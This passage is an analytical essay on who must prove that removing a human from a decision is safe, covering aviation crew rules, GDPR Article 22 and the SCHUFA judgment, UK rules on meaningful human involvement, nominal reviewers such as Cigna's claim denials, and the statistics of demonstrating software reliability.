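# The burden of proof for removing a human from a decision, in aviation, medicine, credit and content moderation

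## Burdens, standards and defaults: the terms of the question

When a machine takes over a check that a person used to make, someone has to judge whether the change is safe, often on thin evidence. In law, the burden of proof is the duty to produce evidence and to persuade, and the party that bears it loses if the evidence is missing or evenly balanced. In automation, the burden falls either on those who want to remove the person from the decision or on those who want to keep the person. The question of who bears it arises wherever software can do part of a skilled person's job, including in aviation, medicine, consumer credit and online content moderation.

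European Union rules require two pilots on duty at the controls of every jet in commercial service, even in cruise. Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot sleep during part of the cruise while the other flies alone. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, calls this extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO) and distinguishes it from single-pilot operations (SiPO), in which no second pilot is aboard. To change the rule, the agency requires an equivalent level of safety, meaning that the new arrangement must be at least as safe as the one it replaces.

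EASA could ask aircraft makers to show that one waking pilot with better equipment is as safe as two, or it could allow the change unless pilots' unions and passengers show that it is not. Rutten, Zon and Roelen concluded in their *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (2025), a study for the agency, that nobody can at present demonstrate equivalence. That finding keeps both pilots at the controls if the makers bear the burden of proof. If the objectors bear it, one pilot could sleep while the other flies, because the objectors have not demonstrated danger either.

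### Producing evidence, persuading, and losing by default

Lawyers use "burden of proof" for two different duties. The burden of production is the duty to come forward with evidence. The burden of persuasion is the risk of losing if the evidence is evenly balanced. O'Connor (1994), writing for a majority of the US Supreme Court in *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries*, had to distinguish the two. Andrew Ondecko had mined coal for 31 years and claimed benefits for black lung disease. The judge who heard the claim found the evidence evenly balanced and awarded the benefits under the Department of Labor's "true doubt" rule, which resolved ties in the claimant's favor. The Supreme Court rejected the rule. A federal statute puts the burden of proof on whoever asks for an order, and the Court read this as the burden of persuasion, so a claimant with the same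 evenly balanced evidence must lose.

The case also shows that different parties can bear the burden of proof on different issues. To decide whether mine work had caused the disease, the judge relied on a presumption that ten years in the mines proved the cause unless someone showed otherwise. A regulator could likewise require a manufacturer to prove that its software works and require objectors to prove that pilots will misuse it.

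A default is the outcome that stands when nobody has met the burden of proof. Under a human-required default, a person must stay in the decision until someone shows that automation is good enough. Under an automation-permitted default, a machine may decide alone until someone shows that it does harm or breaks a rule. The default decides the outcome only when the evidence is missing or balanced. If good trials show that a machine catches everything the person caught and more, it would be allowed under either default, and if they show that it misses most of what the person caught, it would be allowed under neither. With new automation, such evidence is often missing. The cockpit proposal depends partly on systems to help the pilots brief each other when one leaves or returns, and Rutten and colleagues could not estimate how well these would work because the makers had not supplied details.

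The traditional view is that whoever disturbs the existing state of affairs should carry the burden of proof. The State Bar of Michigan gives this reason for placing it on the plaintiff in most civil suits. The principle favours requiring a human wherever a person does the job today, but it also protects a machine that already does the job. The default therefore depends on which is already in place and has little to do with safety.

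Hay and Spier (1997), in *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, offer a reason that does not depend on history. In their model, the party with the burden presents evidence only when it is favourable, and the opponent, who wins if nothing appears, presents none. A court that wants to keep down the cost of evidence should therefore compare two expected costs. Translated to automation, the objector should carry the burden only if

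(probability of harm) × (objector's cost of showing harm) < (probability of no harm) × (maker's cost of showing there is none).

Suppose, as an invented example, that proof costs an outside objector ten times as much as it costs the maker. The burden then belongs on the objector only if fewer than one in eleven such removals does harm. The model assumes that both sides already know what the evidence shows. This overstates what objectors know, since in the cockpit case even researchers working for the regulator lacked the makers' details. The model also leaves out the consequences of wrong decisions, which matter in setting the standard of proof.

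### The standard of proof as a ratio of costs

The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be to meet the burden, and it is a separate choice from who carries that burden. Hay and Spier imagine a defendant who could have produced a perfectly reliable recording of the event but did not; a court can infer that the recording was unfavourable whether it requires 1 percent or 99 percent certainty.

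Courts describe their standards of proof in words, and some theorists translate these into probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* gives typical readings of above 0.5 for the ordinary civil standard, about 0.75 to 0.8 for "clear and convincing evidence", and around 0.95 for proof beyond reasonable doubt. The entry also derives such thresholds from how harmful each of the two possible mistakes is, which in a criminal court are convicting the innocent and acquitting the guilty. The same derivation applies to automation, where the two mistakes are wrongly removing the human and wrongly keeping them.

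Let p be the probability, given the evidence, that removing the human is safe. Let C1 be the cost of removing the human wrongly, and C2 the cost of keeping the human needlessly. Removal goes wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C1. Keeping the human is a waste with probability p, so its expected cost is p × C2. Removal has the lower expected cost when (1 − p) × C1 < p × C2, which rearranges to

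p > C1 / (C1 + C2).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 1/2, and removal needs only to be more likely safe than not. If a wrong removal is 99 times as bad as keeping a human needlessly (C1 = 99, C2 = 1), the threshold is 99/100. If the evidence then makes it 95 percent likely that removal is safe, removing the human has an expected loss of 0.05 × 99, or 4.95, and keeping the human has an expected loss of 0.95, so the human stays even though removal is very probably safe. The two expected losses are equal at 99 percent, so once the stakes are counted, the case can be "evenly balanced" at a probability far from 50 percent.

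The threshold can also fall below one half. It is 0.2 if keeping the human needlessly is four times as bad as removing the human wrongly. Installing a machine that is probably not safe can then be justified, for example when its mistakes are small and reversible and people come to serious harm while they wait for a person to look at their file. Two regulators can agree on every piece of evidence, and therefore on p, and still disagree about removal because they weigh the two mistakes differently. Much of the argument over defaults is probably of this kind.

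The formula counts the losses from mistakes but leaves out the benefits of correct decisions, although C1 and C2 can include those benefits if each measures the difference between the wrong choice and the right one. A high p may also rest on very little evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an argument by the legal scholar Dale Nance that evidence should be reasonably complete before a court acts on it, including everything a conscientious investigation would be expected to produce. A maker who submits three favourable trials but withholds the design documents would fail that test.

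A threshold also affects people who have not yet come before the regulator. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Legal Concept of Evidence* describe a proposal by Louis Kaplow to set evidential thresholds by their consequences for behaviour at large, rather than only by the costs of error in cases already under way. In automation, a threshold of 0.99 gives a manufacturer reason to run trials it would otherwise skip, but it may also deter another manufacturer from building a useful machine.

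### Compared with what

Someone has to define "safe" before any of this arithmetic can start, and that requires a comparator, the standard against which the automation is measured. It might be the average practitioner, the best one, a fixed target, or no one at all. A machine that misses 4 in every 100 dangerous findings on a scan would be better than the average specialist if the average specialist misses 6, worse than the best if the best misses 2, and unacceptable if the regulator's fixed target is 1. In a hospital with no specialist, where nobody would otherwise read the scan, a machine that missed 40 might still be worth having, as long as its false alarms did little damage.

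In *Automation Rights*, Lobel (2024) complains that debates about AI tend to judge the machine's failures in absolute terms instead of comparing them with people's, which produces a double standard in favour of people. Lobel would compare machine and human on six counts: performance, scale and access, explainability, how easily failures come to light, prospects for improvement, and liability. The complaint is fair, but the comparison may not favour the same side on every count. A machine may be more accurate than a person but harder to question, and someone still has to decide how much explanation to give up for greater accuracy.

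Removing a human usually changes a whole arrangement of people and equipment, rather than just replacing one person with one machine. In the cockpit, the baseline is two pilots and the automation they already use, and current rules even let one pilot take a short controlled rest. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) make the general point in *Humans in the Loop* that such systems are more than the sum of their parts, so testing the person and the software separately does not show how the two perform together.

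### Five places for a person

"Removing the human" can mean several things, because a person can have different roles in the decision loop. The loop consists of the steps from information to action in one decision, including any check or appeal. The table distinguishes five roles, using a loan application as the example.

| Role | What the person does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding | Reads the file and approves or refuses, perhaps with advice from software | There is no decision |
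| Confirming each case | Signs off the software's proposal before it takes effect | The application waits |
| Holding a veto | May stop the software's decision in a particular case | The software's decision stands |
| Monitoring | Watches approval rates and error reports, and can adjust or halt the system | The software goes on deciding |
| Hearing appeals | Reconsiders a refusal if the applicant complains | The refusal stands |

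The largest step is from confirming decisions to holding a veto over them. If a loan officer must confirm each decision, a bad one is held up until the officer acts, but an officer with only a veto has to notice the problem and intervene in time. The same officer may sit at the same desk after the change, and the usual terms do not distinguish the two roles. Crootof and colleagues define a human "in the loop" as an individual involved in a single, particular algorithmic decision, which covers both the officer who signs every loan and the one who may intervene in any of them. Their other categories are a human "on the loop", who oversees the process, and "off the loop" systems, which run without human involvement or oversight.

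What someone has to prove also depends on why a human was involved in the decision. Crootof and colleagues list many purposes, including correcting errors, justifying the decision, protecting the dignity of those it affects, providing someone to hold accountable and slowing a process that would otherwise run too fast. A trial showing that software makes no more mistakes than a loan officer is relevant to correcting errors, but it doesn't show that a refused applicant will get a reason or be able to hold anyone accountable. A nominal human, who is formally part of a decision but lacks the authority, information, time or skill to change it, may serve none of these purposes, and identifying one requires separate tests.

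### Proof before deployment and proof after it

Proof can come before the machine is put into use, from trials, simulations and past records, or afterwards, from monitoring, complaints and lawsuits. Proof beforehand protects the first people the machine would have harmed, but it relies on predictions about conditions nobody has yet observed. Proof gathered afterwards comes from real use, but someone may have to be harmed to supply it.

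In a lawsuit, the person harmed may also have to prove the case. *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022) describes three kinds of liability. Under fault-based liability, the victim must show that the defendant caused the damage intentionally or negligently. Under EU product liability, the victim must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. Under strict liability, the victim need only show that the risk for which the defendant is legally responsible materialised. Fernández Llorca and colleagues use cases about cleaning robots, delivery drones and robots in education to argue that opaque and unpredictable systems make fault, defect and causation hard to prove, even when the defendant hands over documentation, training data and logs. Experts have proposed remedies that include presumptions in the victim's favour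 and a full reversal of the burden. The machines in those three cases can cause physical damage, which at least lets the victim know that something went wrong, whereas a person wrongly refused a loan may never find out that the refusal was a mistake.

A human-required default usually goes with proof before deployment, and an automation-permitted default with proof afterwards, but other combinations are possible. A regulator can admit a machine provisionally and require the operator to show from live results that it is safe, with approval withdrawn if the operator fails to do so. The burden then stays on the operator even though the proof comes after deployment. This makes most sense where harm shows up quickly and the operator can undo it, since both lower C1. A practical weakness is that removing the person leaves no new human decisions to compare with the machine's, unless the operator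 reserves some cases for people to decide.

### The four sectors

Flight automation includes autopilots, warning systems and equipment that might one day replace a second pilot. Removing a pilot who is still needed can kill everyone aboard, while keeping one who is no longer needed costs the airline a salary.

Clinical decision support is software that uses a patient's data to suggest a diagnosis, a level of risk or a treatment, which a clinician may or may not check. An unchecked error can injure a patient, and so can a long wait for a check that would have added nothing.

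Credit scoring uses an applicant's financial history to estimate how likely they are to repay, and a lender can approve or reject the application on the score alone. If the lender wrongly removes the loan officer, it may deny credit to reliable borrowers or give others loans they cannot repay. Keeping an officer unnecessarily makes credit slower and more expensive, and the officer's prejudices can influence decisions.

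Content moderation means finding posts that break the law or an online platform's rules and removing, hiding or labelling them. Letting a machine act alone when it shouldn't can suppress legitimate speech, while requiring an unnecessary human check leaves harmful posts up longer and makes someone look at them.

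## When a human has in fact been removed

A lender that must prove its software safe before removing the loan officer can avoid this requirement by keeping the officer, allowing ten seconds for each file and saying that a person still decides. The officer has not formally been removed, so the lender has nothing to prove. A stricter standard of proof makes this option more attractive, since one salary may cost far less than the trials needed to reach a threshold of 0.99.

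The same loophole exists where the law permits automation by default. Such laws usually attach duties to decisions made by machines alone, such as telling people about them and hearing their objections, and a lender can escape these duties by claiming that a person was involved. Keeping a human in name only is arguably worse than openly removing one, because applicants believe that someone has checked their case, and nobody has tested how well the machine works without human checks. Deciding whether the burden of proof has been met therefore requires first establishing whether the human has in fact been removed.

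### "Based solely on automated processing"

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, contains the best-known legal test. Article 22(1) gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing". This includes profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, for instance to predict whether they will repay a loan. The right applies only if the decision changes the person's legal position or has a comparably serious effect on them. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

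The EU's Court of Justice reads the article as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes it, although the text speaks of a right. The prohibition does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. A firm that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the outcome. The default is therefore to require a human, but it is unusual because none of the exceptions requires anyone to show that the machine is as good as the person it replaces.

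Whether the article covers a decision depends on the word "solely". Read literally, the word would let a single click by an employee take a decision outside the article. European data protection authorities rejected that reading in 2017 guidelines, which require more than token human involvement, according to *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026).

### The SCHUFA judgment

The Court of Justice first interpreted Article 22 in December 2023, as Noguera explains in *Introductory Note to Case C-634/21*, published with the text of the judgment. The case concerned SCHUFA, a private German credit agency that uses the past behaviour of people with similar characteristics to predict how likely a person is to repay. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the proceedings as OQ after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her.

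OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase data she said was wrong. The agency told her her score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said that it only sent information to its contractual partners, who made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected her complaint in 2020. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision.

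Many firms had relied on an argument like SCHUFA's. Noguera writes that a bank employee made the final decision to refuse OQ, and that companies had generally understood such a last human step to keep them outside the scope of Article 22. The judgment never mentions the employee and refers only to the bank, or to a "third party" that receives the score.

The Court considered three conditions. First, there had to be a decision, and the Court held that this concept was broad enough to cover the result of a creditworthiness calculation. Second, the decision had to rest solely on automated processing, which the scoring plainly did. Third, it had to affect the person significantly, and on this point the Court relied on the Wiesbaden judges' finding that when a consumer applied to a bank for a loan, an insufficient score led to refusal "in almost all cases".

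The Court then considered what would happen if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision. OQ could not have demanded an explanation from SCHUFA, because it would not have decided anything, or got one from the bank, because a bank generally does not know how the agency arrived at the score. Article 22's conditions on automated decisions would not have applied to the score either, despite its effect on her. To close this gap, the Court held that an agency's automated score is itself an automated individual decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in making, carrying out or ending a contract.

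The ruling made credit scores unlawful unless one of the exceptions applies. It left the Wiesbaden court to check whether a German statute on scoring provided one, which that court seriously doubted. In a separate case, decided in February 2025, the Court of Justice considered the kind of secrecy OQ had met. Rijo reports that firms must now explain the procedure and principles they actually applied, and must put any claim of trade secrecy to an authority or a court instead of refusing to answer.

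The Court located the decision in the scoring, a step that involved no person, and did not ask how long the bank's employee spent on the file or whether she could have overruled the score. This approach deals with a lender that keeps a clerk for show, since nobody has to investigate the clerk. But it makes the agency's legal position depend on how its customers use the score. If SCHUFA sells the same score to one bank that almost always follows it and another that treats it as a minor factor, the score is a decision at the first bank and perhaps only information at the second. The Court did not say how often a lender must follow a score before the lender "draws strongly" on it.

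Some cases involve no person at any step. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the Dutch regulator found that between 2018 and 2022 Uber's software deactivated drivers' accounts because of suspected fraud or poor reviews. Most of the deactivations it describes were temporary, but drivers lost their Uber income while their accounts were inactive. Uber has appealed. A fine of that size gives other companies a strong reason to involve a person in such decisions, but less reason to make sure that person can change the outcome.

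### The UK definition of meaningful involvement

Since 5 February 2026, UK law has directly addressed decisions in which a human is involved only in name, as part of a reform that also relaxed the general restriction on automated decisions. Under Article 22A of the UK's version of the GDPR, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". A parallel rule for the police, in the Data Protection Act 2018, uses the same words. It also requires anyone applying them to consider how far the decision was reached by profiling. It lets a minister specify, with Parliament's approval, cases that do or do not count as meaningful involvement, so the government could in principle classify nominal involvement as meaningful.

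The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, has set out in draft what it expects of a reviewer. In the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where ADM stands for automated decision-making, the reviewer must

- assess the decision at a point where doing so can affect the outcome,
- be able to influence that outcome,
- have the discretion and authority to alter it,
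- have the training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks, and
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The ICO wants this review done for every decision about a person. Spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions have had no human involvement. The review must also come before the organisation applies the decision. Designing the system does not count, since that happens before anyone's case arises, and neither does entering the data. In one of the ICO's examples, a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and a manager reviews the record before deciding to issue a warning. That is meaningful involvement, even though the manager relies on machine-collected data.

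These criteria are not yet final. The ICO closed its consultation on the draft on 29 May 2026, and its list of *Technology* guidance in development dates the final version "Winter 2026". In *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising, the ICO still called the guidance forthcoming on 13 November. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that the draft puts more emphasis than before on the reviewer's own capacity. The ICO has long considered the reviewer's authority too, including its informal side. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) describes an earlier ICO view that reviewers must be confident that nobody will penalise them for overriding the system.

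Evidence gathered by the ICO suggested that automated recruitment tools were doing more than supporting human decisions, although most employers using them believed that was all they did. In a case study in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, software marks each candidate red, amber or green. The hiring manager can see every answer and has been trained to review every score, but in practice studies the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red candidates' rejections as solely automated. The manager therefore makes real decisions about some applicants, but gives no real review to those the software has marked down.

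### Four conditions for a real check

The legal criteria largely come down to four things that a person needs in order to change a decision for a good reason.

| Condition | What the person needs | Sign that it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Power to change the outcome without suffering for it | Overrides count against the reviewer's targets |
| Information | The facts of the case, preferably including some that the machine did not use | The reviewer sees only a score or a colour |
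| Time | Long enough to consider the case before the decision takes effect | The caseload leaves a few seconds per file |
| Competence | Enough skill to recognise an error, and knowledge of where the system tends to fail | The reviewer has never learned how the software works |

A person who lacks any one of these is a nominal human, even if they have the others. An experienced radiologist with an hour to spare can't correct a reading of a scan that the software doesn't display. Averaging the four conditions would therefore be a mistake, as would letting a reviewer's strong qualifications make up for an impossible workload.

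Someone who meets all four conditions may still approve everything unread, because the conditions describe only what a person is able to do. Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, suggest that this is a real danger. In the Verfassungsblog article *A Warm Body in the Loop*, Schwemer and Koivisto (2025) argue that EU law often risks securing only the appearance of oversight. They want the quality, timing and expertise of human input assessed empirically rather than assumed. The four conditions are a first screen that can show that a check is nominal but cannot prove that it works.

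### Four hard cases

A bank clerk who receives a credit score and nearly always follows it may have formal authority to approve a low-scoring applicant, but that authority means little if the bank holds clerks responsible for every exception that ends in default and never for turning away a good customer. More often, the problem is that the clerk lacks information. As the Court of Justice observed, the lender generally doesn't know how the agency produced the score. The clerk might still catch an error if they also have the applicant's payslips and can phone with questions, but if they see only the score, they can only repeat it.

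A bank cannot tell from a clerk's rate of agreement with the score whether the clerk reads the files. Suppose 2 in every 100 refusals proposed by the score are mistakes. A perfect clerk would overturn 2 percent of the refusals, and a clerk who never reads the files would overturn none. But a batch of 50 refusals has a 36 percent chance (0.98 to the power of 50) of containing no mistakes, in which case the two clerks' records would be identical. The earlier ICO view described by Data Protection Report allows for this, since it treats routine agreement as a warning sign when reviewers also cannot show that they genuinely assessed the cases. A bank could get better evidence by inserting some files with known errors, such as an income with a missing digit, and counting how many the clerk finds.

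The perfect clerk counts as a human remaining in the decision under the four conditions, and probably under the UK definition too. Under the SCHUFA judgment, however, the agency's score might still count as an automated decision, because a low score leads to refusal in 98 percent of cases. The two answers concern different steps, the clerk's review and the agency's scoring. An applicant would go to the clerk for a second opinion and to the agency to find out how the score was produced.

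The insurer's doctor is an easier case on the reported facts. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong reported in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (ProPublica, 2023) that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A system called PxDx compared the diagnosis on a claim with the procedures Cigna accepted for it. Doctors could then reject the mismatched claims in batches without opening a patient's file. Cigna replied that the system handled routine claims, sped up payment, and denied nobody care because it ran after treatment.

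Those doctors had the authority to approve a claim and the medical training to judge one, but they lacked time and, in practice, information. At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 claims take 100 hours. At five minutes each, they would take 25,000 hours, or roughly 75 doctors working full time for the two months. The saving came from not reading the files, so the lack of time was part of the system's design.

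Cigna's defence raises a fair question about how much time is enough. Someone can confirm in about a second that two codes don't match, but that task doesn't need a doctor. Judging whether a patient needed the treatment can't be done in a second. How much time is enough therefore depends on what the insurer has promised. In *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, patients argued in a federal court in California that their plans promised a decision on medical necessity by a medical director, and that an algorithm had made it instead. In March 2025 the court let some of their claims go ahead. A court assumes at that stage that the allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish what Cigna's doctors had done. It suggests, though, that a signature may not be enough when a contract promises a doctor's judgement.

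A content moderator who supervises samples is harder to classify. Imagine a platform whose software removes a million posts a day, 2 percent of them wrongly, and a moderator team that examines 1,000 of the removals with plenty of time and skill. The team will find about 20 mistakes and restore those posts. The other 19,980 or so wrongly removed posts stay down. For the author of any one of them, the chance that a person looked was one in a thousand, and under the ICO's approach to spot checks a human has been removed from the decision. (Whether removing a post is significant enough for these rules to apply is a separate question.)

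The team can still be useful. Twenty mistakes in 1,000 is a usable estimate of the error rate, and if the team can tighten the software's settings or switch it off, it may prevent more wrongful removals than it could by reading posts one at a time. But it monitors the system and doesn't confirm individual decisions. The four conditions lead to opposite conclusions for these two roles, so outsiders can't test a platform's claim that "humans oversee our moderation" unless it specifies which role they have. EU law requires platforms to involve qualified staff when users complain, but this helps only the users who complain.

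The conditions fit the pilot least well. A pilot monitoring an autopilot has full authority to disconnect it, a panel of instruments and years of training. But the autopilot makes small adjustments continuously, and no pilot reviews each one before it takes effect. If the ICO's demand for a review of every decision were applied literally, almost all automated flight would count as flight without a human, which is absurd. The ICO's criteria are for decisions about people, where someone can review the file before the decision is issued. In the cockpit, the useful question is whether the pilot can notice a developing fault and correct it before the aircraft becomes unrecoverable.

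Whether a pilot is a real safeguard depends on the time available, which changes during the flight. In cruise, a pilot may have minutes to work out why the aircraft is drifting off course. Shortly before landing there may be only seconds, which may not be enough for a pilot who must first work out what the autopilot is doing. Competence can change too, if a pilot who rarely flies by hand gets worse at it. So the same person may be a real safeguard against one failure and a nominal one against another. Under the proposal to let one of two pilots sleep in cruise, for example, the sleeping pilot keeps all their authority and skill but has no information and no time to act until someone wakes them. That leaves two pilots to handle a slow fuel leak but only one to handle a sudden loss of control.

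### Who has to show that the human is real

In the clearest cases, one condition is obviously missing. In the rest, people will disagree about how many seconds are enough or how much training a reviewer needs, and the outcome may depend on who bears the burden of proving whether a human has been removed. Different people may also meet different conditions. A junior clerk may know the file while only a manager may approve exceptions, and whether together they provide a real check depends on whether the clerk's doubts reach the manager in time.

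The GDPR's accountability principle gives a partial answer by requiring an organisation to be able to demonstrate that it handles personal data lawfully. In its draft, the ICO tells organisations to record how a person was involved. In its recruitment work, it faulted employers because they could not consistently show how they had kept managers from relying too heavily on the scores. Hay and Spier's comparison of costs also favours putting the burden on the organisation, which has the logs, caseloads and override rates, while a refused applicant knows only the outcome.

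However, a cursory review can still leave a complete record. A lender can have its clerks tick a box marked "considered" for every decision, even if they spend only ten seconds on each. Timings, workloads and the results of planted errors are harder to fake, and planted errors also measure how much the person adds. If a clerk catches eight of ten, the lender has a first estimate of the rate that any replacement would have to match. If the clerk catches none, the software has in effect been deciding alone, and the lender should already have to meet the burden of proof it hoped to avoid.

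## How much evidence shows that automation is as good as the human

If a clerk catches eight of ten planted errors, the 95 percent confidence interval for the clerk's true catch rate runs from 44 to 97 percent. (Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate at least 95 percent of the time.) The lender therefore can't tell whether a replacement has to catch fewer than half of the errors or nearly all of them to match the clerk. More trials would narrow the range, but when the errors that matter are rare, the number of trials needed can be impractical.

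### What a clean record can prove

Suppose software handles n cases without a failure. If its true chance of failing on each case is p, and the cases are independent of each other, the chance of a clean run is (1 − p)^n. Values of p that make this chance smaller than 5 percent are hard to reconcile with the clean run. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for small p gives an upper limit of

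p ≈ 3/n,

where the 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up from 2.996. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean cases the failure rate could still be as high as 1 percent, and after 3,000 it could be 0.1 percent. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so the tester then needs over half as many cases again to support the same claim.

The usual target for the most dangerous failures of an aircraft system is fewer than one in a billion flying hours. By the rule of three, a test to show that a system meets this target would need three billion hours without a failure. A thousand aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take a thousand years to fly that many hours. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that the target is not excessive. A system that just meets the target still has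 about a 10 percent chance of failing catastrophically at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), calculated the expected wait for one failure of a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. With 10,000 copies running at once, it is 114 years. They also considered fixing each bug as it appeared and extrapolating the improvement. In one experimental program, the failure rate fell from 98 percent of inputs to under 0.1 percent over six bugs. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 bugs, but finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Testing removes the frequent faults first, so each later fault takes longer to find and fixing it improves reliability less.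 A repair can also introduce a new fault, so testers need another long run without failures after each repair to rule that out.

Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by a Bayesian method, which updates an observer's prior belief using evidence. For an observer who starts with no opinion, software that has run for t hours without failing has an even chance of running for another t hours. After 1,000 such hours, the same observer would put its chance of running for another million at about one in a thousand. An observer who is confident after this test that the software will run for a million hours must have been nearly as confident before it.

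*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. It compared a hypothetical fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, with the US rate of 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. The table gives the results at 95 percent confidence. The last row also requires 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting an improvement of that size if it exists.

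| What the test has to show | Miles needed for deaths | Time for 100 cars | Miles needed for injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if the cars have no failures at all | 275 million | 12.5 years | 3.9 million |
| The cars' rate, to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion | 400 years | 125 million |
| A rate 20 percent below the human one | 11 billion | 500 years | 161 million |

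The smaller the difference in safety between automated cars and human drivers, the more miles it takes to detect. If the cars were only 5 percent safer, showing a difference in deaths would take 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes accepts 50 percent confidence for components. Applying that level here would cut the 275 million miles to about 64 million.

Ten years later, much of this mileage exists. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 220.6 million miles with no human driver by March 2026, and in September it put its total at 270 million autonomous miles. Over the 220.6 million miles, its cars had about three crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, compared with about 50 expected for average drivers on comparable streets. Luck can't plausibly explain a gap that large. But the company compared serious crashes, which are more common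 than deaths, and the difference was much larger than 20 percent. Most importantly, the evidence came from a taxi service that regulators had already let operate without drivers, so nobody could have supplied it before they gave permission.

Medicine, credit and moderation have an advantage in testing because software can work through stored cases much faster than new ones arrive. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system could meet the aviation target after about 16 months of testing if it receives one input a day and each input takes a tenth of a second to check. A lender can run a million old applications through new software overnight. However, testers also need the right answer to each case, and finding it can take far longer than running the software. A lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

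### Evidence other than testing

*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a mailing list on system safety, objects to Kalra and Paddock on the grounds that developers already know something about a car before they road-test it. The post instead asks how much the driving adds to the claims the developer could already make. This is more realistic, but those earlier claims then need their own justification.

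A developer's good record is limited evidence that its next product will be reliable enough. Littlewood and Strigini imagine a company whose last n products all met the required standard. If nothing else is known and the projects are comparable, the chance that the next one will meet it is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes that is 11/12, which leaves about an 8 percent chance of failure, far too high for an aircraft control system. Mathematical proofs can show that a design has a certain property, such as never reaching a deadlock, but they apply to a formal description of the software and its surroundings, which may leave out something important.

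Engineers have also tried having separate teams write versions of a program and letting the versions vote. If three versions each fail once in a million runs, and do so independently, two of them will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, which Butler and Finelli describe, 27 versions of a program each processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that makes one version fail is more likely to make another fail, even if the teams never spoke to each other. A hundred years of testing would most likely miss a joint failure that happens once in ten million hours.

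Certifiers of airliner software have therefore not asked for a measured failure probability. They have relied on good practice and documentation, which Littlewood and Strigini think provide much less assurance than is needed. Kalra and Paddock recommend simulations, tests of chosen scenarios and pilot studies, along with rules that regulators plan from the start to revise as results come in, but they accept that some uncertainty will remain.

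Another approach is to require less reliability from the software. Littlewood and Strigini report that British nuclear guidance told assessors never to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so the plant needs separate protection for when it does fail. By the rule of three, 30,000 demands without a failure would support that figure, and a test of that size is feasible. Johnson and Butler's *Design for Validation* similarly recommends keeping the number of interacting parts small enough to analyze. Requiring less of the software seems the most promising of the alternatives because the claim becomes small enough to check. It can also justify keeping a human as the separate protection, as long as the human doesn't fail on the same cases as the machine.

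### No worse by more than a margin

Where errors are common enough to count, a regulator can compare the machine directly with the arrangement it would replace, but a small trial can mislead. Suppose a hospital has its specialists read 1,000 scans and software read another 1,000, and each side misses two tumours. The trial shows no difference, but with so few scans, the software's true miss rate could be more than double the specialists' 0.2 percent, at about 0.33 percentage points higher.

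A non-inferiority trial tests whether a new method is not worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. The investigators calculate the difference in miss rates, add an allowance for chance, and declare the machine non-inferior only if the total is below the margin. A small trial needs a large allowance for chance, so it will usually fail even if the machine is good. The large breast-screening trial in the section on medicine had this design.

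Suppose the specialists miss 0.2 percent of cases and the hospital will accept a machine that misses up to 0.24 percent, a margin of 0.04 percentage points. It wants at most a 5 percent chance of approving a machine that is worse by the full margin, and an 80 percent chance of approving one that is exactly as good as the specialists. The number of cases needed in each arm, meaning each of the two groups, is

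n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2p(1 − p) / d²,

where p is the miss rate and d is the margin. The values 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5 percent and the 80 percent. Here p is 0.002 and d is 0.0004, so

n = 6.18 × 0.003992 / 0.00000016, or about 154,000 per arm.

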